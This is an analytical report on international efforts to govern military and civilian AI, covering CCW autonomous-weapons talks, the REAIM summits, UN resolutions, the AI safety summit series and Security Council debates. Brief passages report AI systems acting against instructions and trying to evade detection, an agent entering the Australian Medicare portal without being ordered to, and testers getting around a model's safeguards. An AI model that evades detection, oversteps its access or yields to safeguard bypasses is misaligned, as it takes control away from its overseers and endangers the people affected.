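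Reports conflict on where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, but Antena 3 counts them among the opponents. Politico's account may explain the difference. It reports that France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both may have wanted wording that would keep the largest military powers in the talks.

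According to Clubic, 95 of the 128 parties supported a treaty. At the end of the week Russia demanded that the final decision not mention negotiating a binding treaty. Several states that wanted rules, including Austria and Brazil, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. At about 4:30 on the morning of 21 November the conference announced a compromise under which the parties will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. The experts will report in 2028 with recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

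Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that conference president Julien Thöni of Switzerland said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". UN bodies often use its replacement, "elaborate", for drafting treaties, so the change is less of a defeat than it may seem. The committee that wrote the UN's 2024 convention on cybercrime, for example, had a mandate to "elaborate" one. But that mandate specified a convention. The vaguer noun "instrument" matters more than the verb, because an instrument can be a treaty, a code of conduct or a set of guidelines.

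### A step forward or another delay

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a significant achievement. Thöni stressed that after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had agreed to start work on an instrument. Anews reports that Nakamitsu acknowledged the outcome could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically, but said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Some negotiators said the agreement showed that UN disarmament diplomacy could still work.

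The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and said states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and another campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Their main worry is that two more years of talks would give autonomous weapons time to spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of these weapons.

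The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, under which the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument. They must now work on the instrument itself and recommend its legal form. They also start with a definition that Russia, China and the United States have all accepted. An agreed document of some kind in 2028 is therefore quite likely.

A binding agreement is much less likely. The experts still need consensus, and in September Russia and Turkey both rejected new obligations. The CCW's record is also discouraging. Antena 3 notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although its parties agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing explosive remnants of war. Nakamitsu is right that the path is open, but it was also open after 2023, and the new decision does not make it harder for one state to block an agreement.

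### Whether to leave the CCW

Human Rights Watch has recommended other routes since before the latest deadlock. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), it urged states to find an effective forum for negotiating a treaty. They could work outside the UN, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly, which started the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

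The CCW itself offers a partial way around the veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask the others for their views. If a majority of at least 65 parties agrees, a conference open to all states must follow. Based on the numbers from September or November, supporters could probably call one if they were willing to go against the United States and Russia. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents who attended could therefore claim a veto over the result.

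The main objection to a majority treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons would not join. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even calling for negotiations in October 2026, and China abstained. Likewise, no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Supporters of the CCW add that without the major military powers, negotiators may lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules. Britain said in September that any future process must continue to draw on legal, military and technical expertise.

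This objection is strong as a prediction about the major powers, but it does not show that staying in the CCW would restrain them, because Russia and the United States oppose binding rules there too. For the next few years, the realistic choice may be between a treaty they do not join and a document they accept because it does not bind them. The document could still be useful if their armed forces applied it, for instance by using the agreed definition to decide which weapons need special controls. A treaty could be stricter and would give its members a common standard to write into their own laws, which would matter if the weapons spread as widely as Hehir expects.

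The effect of a majority treaty would depend heavily on the states between the two camps. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany all develop weapons that use AI, according to Antena 3. If most of them joined, the treaty would cover a large part of the arms industry even without the largest powers; otherwise, it would mainly bind states that make few such weapons. Their reluctance in November suggests that supporters cannot yet count on them. That is a better reason to continue in the CCW until 2028 than the hope that Russia will change its mind.

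Supporters who leave the GGE can still use its work. Blanchard and Goussac recommended in 2025 that any state seeking an instrument build on the rolling text, whatever forum and legal form it prefers. A conference that decides by majority vote could start from the definition agreed in September and restore the clauses on predictability, ethics and development that the GGE removed. It could also add the ban on weapons that target people, which the GGE never took up.

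## Summits and UN talks on the wider military use of AI

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most of the AI that armed forces use. It would not cover targeting software such as Maven if people approve its recommendations, or software that sorts intelligence, manages supplies or advises commanders. If the CCW's narrow mandate led governments to create other forums, those forums should deal mainly with these uses.

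The summits and UN talks on military AI mostly do fill gaps in arms control. In 2024 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on military AI in general. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views "with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution. They had also started the REAIM summits in 2023, which have an equally wide subject.

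### How REAIM works

According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Netherlands wanted REAIM to extend the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, involve companies and researchers as well as governments, and give states new momentum to agree on norms. A wider CCW mandate would have met only the first of these aims. Outsiders can attend CCW meetings, but these are mainly for diplomats to negotiate a text.

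The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement to the First Committee, describes military AI as able to protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands, and to do the opposite in the wrong ones. The Dutch government did not set out to ban the technology. South Korea co-hosted the first REAIM summit and held the second in Seoul in September 2024. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes REAIM as led by middle powers from the outset. Such countries have reason to favour summits, because a host can set the agenda and draft the text, whereas in the CCW each is one of 128 parties.

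REAIM has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The host government prepares an outcome text in consultation with others, and each state decides whether to endorse it as a political commitment. Companies, academics and campaigners join the discussions but do not endorse the text. A separate body of experts, the Global Commission on REAIM, published recommendations in September 2025.

Human rights experts criticised the first summit's text because it was not binding and did not deal with weapons that could kill without human intervention. The way the hosts draft the texts has also caused resentment. Russia has had no part in the drafting because the organisers did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. Just Security reports that in June 2026 Russian delegates called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia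 has its own reasons to complain, but the complaint has some basis, since a state that is not invited cannot influence the wording.

### From principles to practical steps

The three outcome texts became more detailed from one summit to the next.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main content | Opportunities and risks; an invitation to write national strategies and principles | Principles on law, responsibility and human involvement | Steps to put the earlier principles into practice |
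| Role of people | People remain responsible for decisions | Appropriate human involvement, including in the use of force | Decision-support systems should support human judgment, not replace it |
| Nuclear weapons | No commitment | Human control over decisions to use them | No mention |
| Endorsements | 57 by the usual count | About 60 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
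| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The A Coruña text from REAIM contains the most specific measures. States would test each system for defined uses, train operators and commanders, keep records throughout the system's life, and set up ways to report incidents. The text encourages each government to name a coordinating official, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also suggests that states share national policies, hold joint exercises, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These last steps are confidence-building measures, because they lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build.

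Nearly every measure has a qualifier that limits what it asks of states. The text invites all stakeholders to act "as applicable". States would take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", share information "where consistent with national security", and explore visits to one another's facilities only "where feasible". Legal reviews of weapons should be "consistent with applicable international legal obligations". Pakistan and Turkey endorsed the text but are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so under that wording they take on no duty under Article 36.

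Several of REAIM's measures, including those on incident reporting, design and traceability, nevertheless resemble measures that objections kept out of the CCW's drafts. A state that disliked them could decline to sign but could not remove them. Scope may explain why REAIM began, but its members could include these measures partly because they were free to go ahead without objectors.

The strike on Minab, about three weeks after the summit, shows how much the text leaves open. Under its clause on decision-support systems, the degree of human involvement should depend on factors such as the operational context, the software's function, and the training and fatigue of the people using it. The clause treats time pressure as a reason for care, but does not specify how many minutes an officer should spend on a recommended target or how recent a satellite image must be. The clause on data concentrates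 on theft, poisoning and manipulation, but the data on the school was old. The text's audit trails and after-action reviews would have been more useful, because they would have preserved evidence of how the software influenced the decision. However, the Pentagon would have controlled them, and the United States had not endorsed the text.

### Why fewer states signed in 2026

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit endorsed the text on its final day. By late February the number was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Some governments needed more time, so the final-day figure overstates the fall in support since the Seoul summit,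 but 45 is still about a quarter below Seoul's total.

Delegates at the summit blamed the quarrel between the United States and its European allies. RSIS mentions fears at the time that Washington would annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn add that governments unsure of their future relations with the great powers find it hard to sign statements those powers might oppose. The list of signatories partly supports this. Twenty-two of the European Union's 27 members signed. The other five, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, are all on the eastern side of NATO and depend heavily on American protection. But Finland and Romania signed, as did Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Two months earlier, 167 states had voted for a UN resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. One vote among 167 is less conspicuous than a signature on a short list, but many governments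 were clearly willing to disagree with Washington.

Firmer wording may also have discouraged some states from signing. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told reporters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government sees the case for restraint but does not want to restrain itself while its adversaries move ahead. The UN votes also fit this explanation, since more than 160 states supported resolutions that required almost nothing of them, while fewer than 50 endorsed a list of steps for their own armed forces.

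Yet the text was not very firm. According to RSIS, it omitted three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations: a binding agreement to keep human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts. It also lacked the nuclear commitment that about 60 states had accepted in Seoul. Removing that clause, the most sensitive one, should have made the text easier to accept, so demanding language does not seem to be the whole explanation.

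Another possibility is that the UN talks made the summits seem less necessary. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea lead both efforts and intend them to complement each other. Even if the sponsors are not rivals, a small foreign ministry that had voted for the UN resolution could still have seen little reason to sign something else. The summit also took place later than the planned date in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks that governments lost momentum while they waited.

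A change of policy in Washington best explains the American refusal, since the United States had also reversed its vote on military AI at the UN a few months earlier. China had already refused to endorse the Seoul text, but it supports UN talks on the same subject, so it seems to object to REAIM or to particular wording more than to discussing military AI. For the other governments, one summit is too little evidence to separate the effect of firmer wording from that of a simultaneous political crisis.

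### The American declaration

The United States presented its own list of commitments, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it. They agreed to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They also agreed to give each system a well-defined purpose and to be able to switch off any that behaved in unintended ways.

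The declaration covered decision support as well as weapons. The endorsing states promised to train personnel not to rely too readily on a computer's output. The Pentagon officials who blamed the Minab strike on overreliance on AI were describing a danger that their government had promised to reduce. The promise was not legally binding, and no outside body could check whether the Pentagon had kept it. Under the declaration, only a state's own defence personnel would audit its methods.

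The United States voluntarily promised to keep the ability to switch off a faulty system, although it resisted a similar requirement in the CCW the same year. The February version included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped it.

The endorsing states met in March 2024 and set up working groups to help one another implement the measures. The United States has since suspended its efforts, despite considerable interest among like-minded states, according to Just Security. The endorsements still stand, but the meetings and training depended on American officials, a particular weakness of a forum led by one government. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of this training and advice. REAIM may be less vulnerable to one government losing interest, because its hosts change.

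### The resolutions at the United Nations

More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean resolution of 2024. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions; Russia and North Korea voted against. The full Assembly's final version, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also encourages states to share good practices with developing countries on a voluntary basis. In 2025 the Secretary-General published the report the sponsors had requested, which Bruun and colleagues describe as his first on the subject.

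The second resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted in favour a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This objection was mostly to what might come later, since the resolution itself mainly called a three-day meeting in Geneva, after which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, would give the First Committee a "written factual summary".

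UN members met from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss AI in the military domain, but the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices. Experts described how armed forces use AI, including Maven in the attack on Iran. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment, and that errors could escalate a conflict or kill civilians.

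Participants were much further apart on what to do. Their options ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering next steps for the General Assembly.

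The First Committee took up those next steps in a third resolution, which it approved on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, more than either earlier resolution received. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This appears to be more than another informal exchange but less than the working group many states wanted in June. The full Assembly usually votes in December.

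### Three major powers, three positions

The United States, Russia and China have treated these forums very differently, as the table shows.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM texts | Endorsed the first two | Not invited | Endorsed the first |
| UN resolution of December 2025 | Against | Against | In favour |
| Geneva exchanges, June 2026 | Absent | Attended | Attended |
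| A new UN process | Opposes a UN role in governing AI | Would accept one that works by consensus and includes the major powers | Supports one |

American opposition goes beyond military AI. At the vote on the 2025 resolution, the United States argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would grossly violate national sovereignty. It gave similar reasons in 2026 for opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations by consensus. The Commission could then meet only informally. According to Just Security, the current administration would almost certainly not take part directly in a new UN process on military AI. The United States has not rejected REAIM in the same way, although it sent a smaller delegation to A Coruña than to Seoul.

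Russia proposed holding talks on military AI in that same Commission. It praised the Commission's universal membership and experience in writing recommendations, and predicted that members could agree on practical guiding principles. Just Security suggests the proposal may have been mischievous, because Russia knew that the United States had just kept the Commission from meeting formally. Even if the United States changed its mind, any state could block the results. Russia therefore supports dialogue only in a limited sense, since it would accept talks whose outcome it could veto.

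China voted for the 2025 resolution and supported a new UN process in Geneva, where it also accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. In November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement in Beijing that backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. Sada Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which cites the South China Morning Post, quotes a scholar in Shanghai who called this a very positive signal. The statement at least shows that China will work with the Netherlands, which founded REAIM. But no one has proposed a limit yet, so China gives up little by supporting a process, and Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that would reduce its current military advantages.

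### UNIDIR's centre and the Nairobi summit

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on the last day of the June exchanges. It combines research, dialogue and training for governments. A permanent staff can keep up with a fast-changing technology between meetings and help delegations that have no experts of their own, but it cannot negotiate for states.

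All five major nuclear powers have helped fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). They include the United States, which rejects UN governance of AI, and Russia, which objects to REAIM. Both may accept research because it creates no commitments.

UNIDIR planned to launch a forum for governments, companies and researchers within the centre on 22 October 2026. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. REAIM has brought the same kinds of participants together since 2023, although ABC News calls the new forum the first international one in which the key players can address the issue. Two related projects are more distinctive. One will write voluntary guidelines for companies, on the reasoning that their design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate lawfully.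 The other examines armed groups, which Geiss said already use AI for planning, operations and logistics.

REAIM will continue alongside the centre. Observers had wondered whether A Coruña would be the last summit, but Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The summit will be the first in Africa, and only four African states are on Spain's list of signatories: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal. Just Security proposes that the organisers concentrate on giving countries of the global south access to the people who develop the technology, which is harder to provide at a UN meeting of diplomats. RSIS recommends that REAIM stop producing new texts and work on carrying out the existing ones. A summit that followed this advice would be harder to judge by the number of signatures, but it might be more useful to an army buying its first decision-support system.

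### One UN process or several

Most states at the June exchanges wanted a single UN process that every country could join. Many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. This is a temporary body, open to all UN members, that meets over several sessions and reports to the General Assembly. Unlike REAIM, it would be open to Russia and not depend on a host government's invitations. Several states wanted to give the group specific tasks, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, because a general debate on military AI could go on indefinitely.

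The main difficulty is the overlap with the CCW. In June nobody knew whether its experts would receive a new mandate in November, but the First Committee had to decide in October. Creating a working group then might have weakened or duplicated the CCW talks, while waiting risked losing a year. Austria, which sponsors the separate resolution on autonomous weapons, faced the same choice. The structured dialogue looks like a compromise, since it lets states continue discussing the subject without committing them to a large new body.

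The CCW's decision in November to continue its talks makes a complete merger unlikely before 2028, because states on both sides of the treaty debate have reasons to wait for the experts' results. Meanwhile, a UN process could cover all military uses of AI except autonomous weapons, as the 2024 resolution did. This would avoid duplicate drafts, but the two categories are hard to separate when an officer merely approves targets that an AI system recommends, so two bodies could write different standards for similar conduct.

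Just Security also warns of fatigue after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, which even large delegations struggled to follow. The Netherlands and South Korea would add to the burden on delegations if they ran REAIM alongside a working group. They would probably argue that the summits serve a different purpose because they include companies and researchers. That is fair as long as the summits do not also negotiate a rival set of principles.

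States would still have to choose a decision rule. Just Security suggests that requiring consensus could make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, because they could block anything they found unacceptable. But Washington is hostile to any UN role, so the rule might attract only Russia, and would give it the same veto it has used in the CCW. Requiring consensus would do little harm to a hotline or an exchange of information about accidents, since these work only if the states concerned want to use them. But for standards on testing or on human review of targets, a majority could write a useful text for its own armed forces without waiting for Russia.

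## Summits and UN bodies on the security risks of civilian AI

The summits and UN talks on military AI do not cover the models that companies sell to the public, although these models can also endanger other countries. Governments worry that people may misuse them, for instance to design a pathogen, make a poison or break into a power company's computers. They also worry that a model may act against its developer's instructions in a way that people cannot stop or correct in time, which specialists call loss of control.

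In 2023 loss of control was mostly a prediction. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, told the UN Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal had already shown that such behaviour can cross a border without anyone ordering it. Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes a European diplomat who asked whether algorithms reacting to one another could one day start a war, and who thought the question clearly fell within the Council's remit.

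No arms control body had a mandate for general-purpose AI models. Each could study how AI affects its own subject, but one such model may be relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and to computer networks. None could require a company to test a model or delay its release, and in 2023 few governments had staff who could have judged the test results.

### The design of the Bletchley summit

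The British government limited its AI Safety Summit of November 2023 to civilian uses of frontier AI. Boulanin reports that observers saw this as a way to avoid repeating or competing with the EU's work on regulation and the debates on military AI in the CCW and the Security Council. The restriction had a drawback, because companies and armies can use the same model, but it gave Britain a subject that no other forum was handling.

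Britain invited the leading AI nations, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Only a few companies could build frontier models, so a small meeting could include most of the people whose decisions mattered. Experts from all these groups met on the first day, and senior representatives of governments and companies met on the second. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak reportedly also wanted to present Britain as an important player in AI.

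The summit's main practical aim was a plan for testing, and it did not discuss regulation. Under the plan, companies committed to test advanced models before and after release, and governments accepted that they should build their own capacity for testing and safety research. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this work and commissioned Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the risks.

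Boulanin calls the Bletchley Declaration relatively weak, because the 28 signatories mostly just recognised that frontier AI poses problems they must address together. They named disinformation, cyber security and biosecurity as particular concerns. But China and the United States signed the same text, which Boulanin considers a major win for Britain given the distrust between London and Beijing. The absence of rules and the exclusion of military uses probably made this easier.

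### From safety to investment and access

The organisers planned a summit every six months. The meetings soon became less frequent, and their subject widened each time.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Emphasis | Severe risks from frontier models | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Investment; open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Development, access and economic benefits |
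| Signatories of the main or ministerial text | 28 states | 27 states and the EU | 58 states on the day | Nearly 90 states and organisations |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

Safety was still central at the Seoul summit. Ministers agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

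The change was much sharper in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the EU followed with a plan for €200 billion. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that the organisers removed the discussion of risk rather than just giving it less prominence. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and Bengio's newly published report was discussed in a back room.

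The final text reflected the same priorities. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 signatory countries on the closing day, including China and India. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) gives 60 by including organisations, and later counts go up to 62 states. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, points out that the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the declaration ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley.

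Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit agreement for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security, whereas Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation. Firmer language on safety might have persuaded Britain to sign but would hardly have satisfied the United States.

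A year later, India focused the New Delhi summit on what poorer countries could gain from AI. The United States signed the declaration this time, along with Britain and China, although its delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same meeting. The declaration was easy to sign because it required so little. The companies' new pledges were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These are useful aims, but they have little to do with security risks such as pathogens or runaway AI agents.

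Since Seoul, the summits have gained signatories as they have moved away from the risks that led Britain to start them. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The host has considerable control over the agenda, so Switzerland could return the focus to security, but it is not obliged to.

### Company commitments and joint testing

The most specific promises from the series are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul. The signatories included the leading American developers, China's Zhipu, and firms from South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would test for severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised not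 to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

That last promise goes further than anything governments have accepted for themselves in these forums. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite its framework. Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the Paris deadline, but several other signatories had not. Because the promise was voluntary, no government penalised those that missed it.

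Governments themselves have contributed mainly through national institutes that test AI models. Britain set up the first, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others soon followed. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed a network that did not include China. Some of these bodies have since changed their names and emphasis. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

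The network's members have run several joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, they gave the same tests to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, partly to learn whether different institutes would get comparable results. In the second, which covered ten languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, they found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. This is a security risk because someone seeking dangerous instructions can ask in any language the model can process. In a third, in 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

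These exercises have mainly produced testing methods rather than conclusions about whether particular models are dangerous. Agreeing on how to test is a necessary step, because two governments cannot act on a danger if their measurements differ. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not have to ask a developer for access to its most advanced unreleased system.

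Tests before release depend on such access. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The British testers could routinely get around the safeguards of Anthropic's model with known techniques. The institutes could report what they found, but they had no power to stop either release.

### Two debates in the Security Council

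Britain used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, less than four months before the Bletchley summit. Guterres told the Council that he would set up an advisory body on how to govern AI internationally. Newsit reports that the body has 39 members from technology companies, governments and universities. In 2024 the body recommended measures including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN later created both.

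France convened another high-level debate on 23 September 2026, and this time the heads of the companies attended. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose platform distributes open models, spoke alongside Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

The company leaders asked governments for more international rules. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, a rapid system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new threats. He told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI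 to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. The ban would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention unless it also led to duties for companies that develop models.

The governments were much further apart than the companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. The previous day, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would encourage AI rather than restrain it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Fu also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through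 monopoly.

Russia accepted that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide how, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). It also insisted that any dialogue take place between governments and work by consensus, as it has insisted on autonomous weapons. Britain took the companies' warnings as a reason for governments to act. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband said that governments could not outsource the protection of their people to private companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

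In principle, the Council has more power than any other forum discussing civilian AI. It can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540 on weapons and non-state actors. But the United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution, and the United States and Russia both reject international control of AI, though in different ways. For now, the Council's main contribution is to make governments state their positions in public and to treat AI incidents as a possible threat to peace.

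### The scientific panel, the Dialogue and the divided vote

The General Assembly created the UN's two standing bodies on civilian AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records approval from very different groups. The EU stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, wanted fair access to the technology and a full part in shaping the rules, and warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it had given up those aims.

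The agreement weakened in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is supposed to write a summary report every year that informs policy without prescribing it. Through Bengio, it has also given scientific advice to the Security Council. Its role is modest, but it can provide an account of the risks that does not come from a company or a rival government.

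The Dialogue has even less authority. The resolution scheduled one meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027, and the Dialogue's format produces exchanges and summaries, not negotiated rules. A government that has suffered an AI incident can therefore describe the problem there, but has no procedure for obtaining help or an explanation from the country where the model was developed.

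In November 2026 Russia introduced a resolution on how the two bodies should work. It went to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, and did not cover military uses of AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its 13 points affirm a central role for the UN and the protection of human rights. CNews reports that a Russian diplomat also emphasised wider access to technology and the danger of a few companies and states monopolising it.

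The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The UN's figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183, the same number that voted on a resolution about sand and dust storms. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Russia's UN mission, quoted in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), gives 24 November. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

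Brazil, China, India and Mexico voted in favour, while Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States were among those against. Many objections concerned procedure more than AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and Mexico asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

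A dispute over who leads the process divided states that had agreed on its structure only 15 months earlier. Many of the 57 governments had welcomed the panel and the Dialogue, so the vote does not show that they oppose a UN role. The split had little to do with biological attacks or loss of control. The committee was discussing AI mainly as a matter of development, which is a priority for most UN members but leaves the security risks to the Security Council, whose permanent members disagree.

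### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

Two weeks before that vote, on 9 November 2026, Macron tried a smaller format again. About 50 leaders, company executives and researchers met in Paris and by video to continue talks from the G7 summit in Évian in June. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

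The list and the wording both vary between versions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists all three countries among those that attended. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

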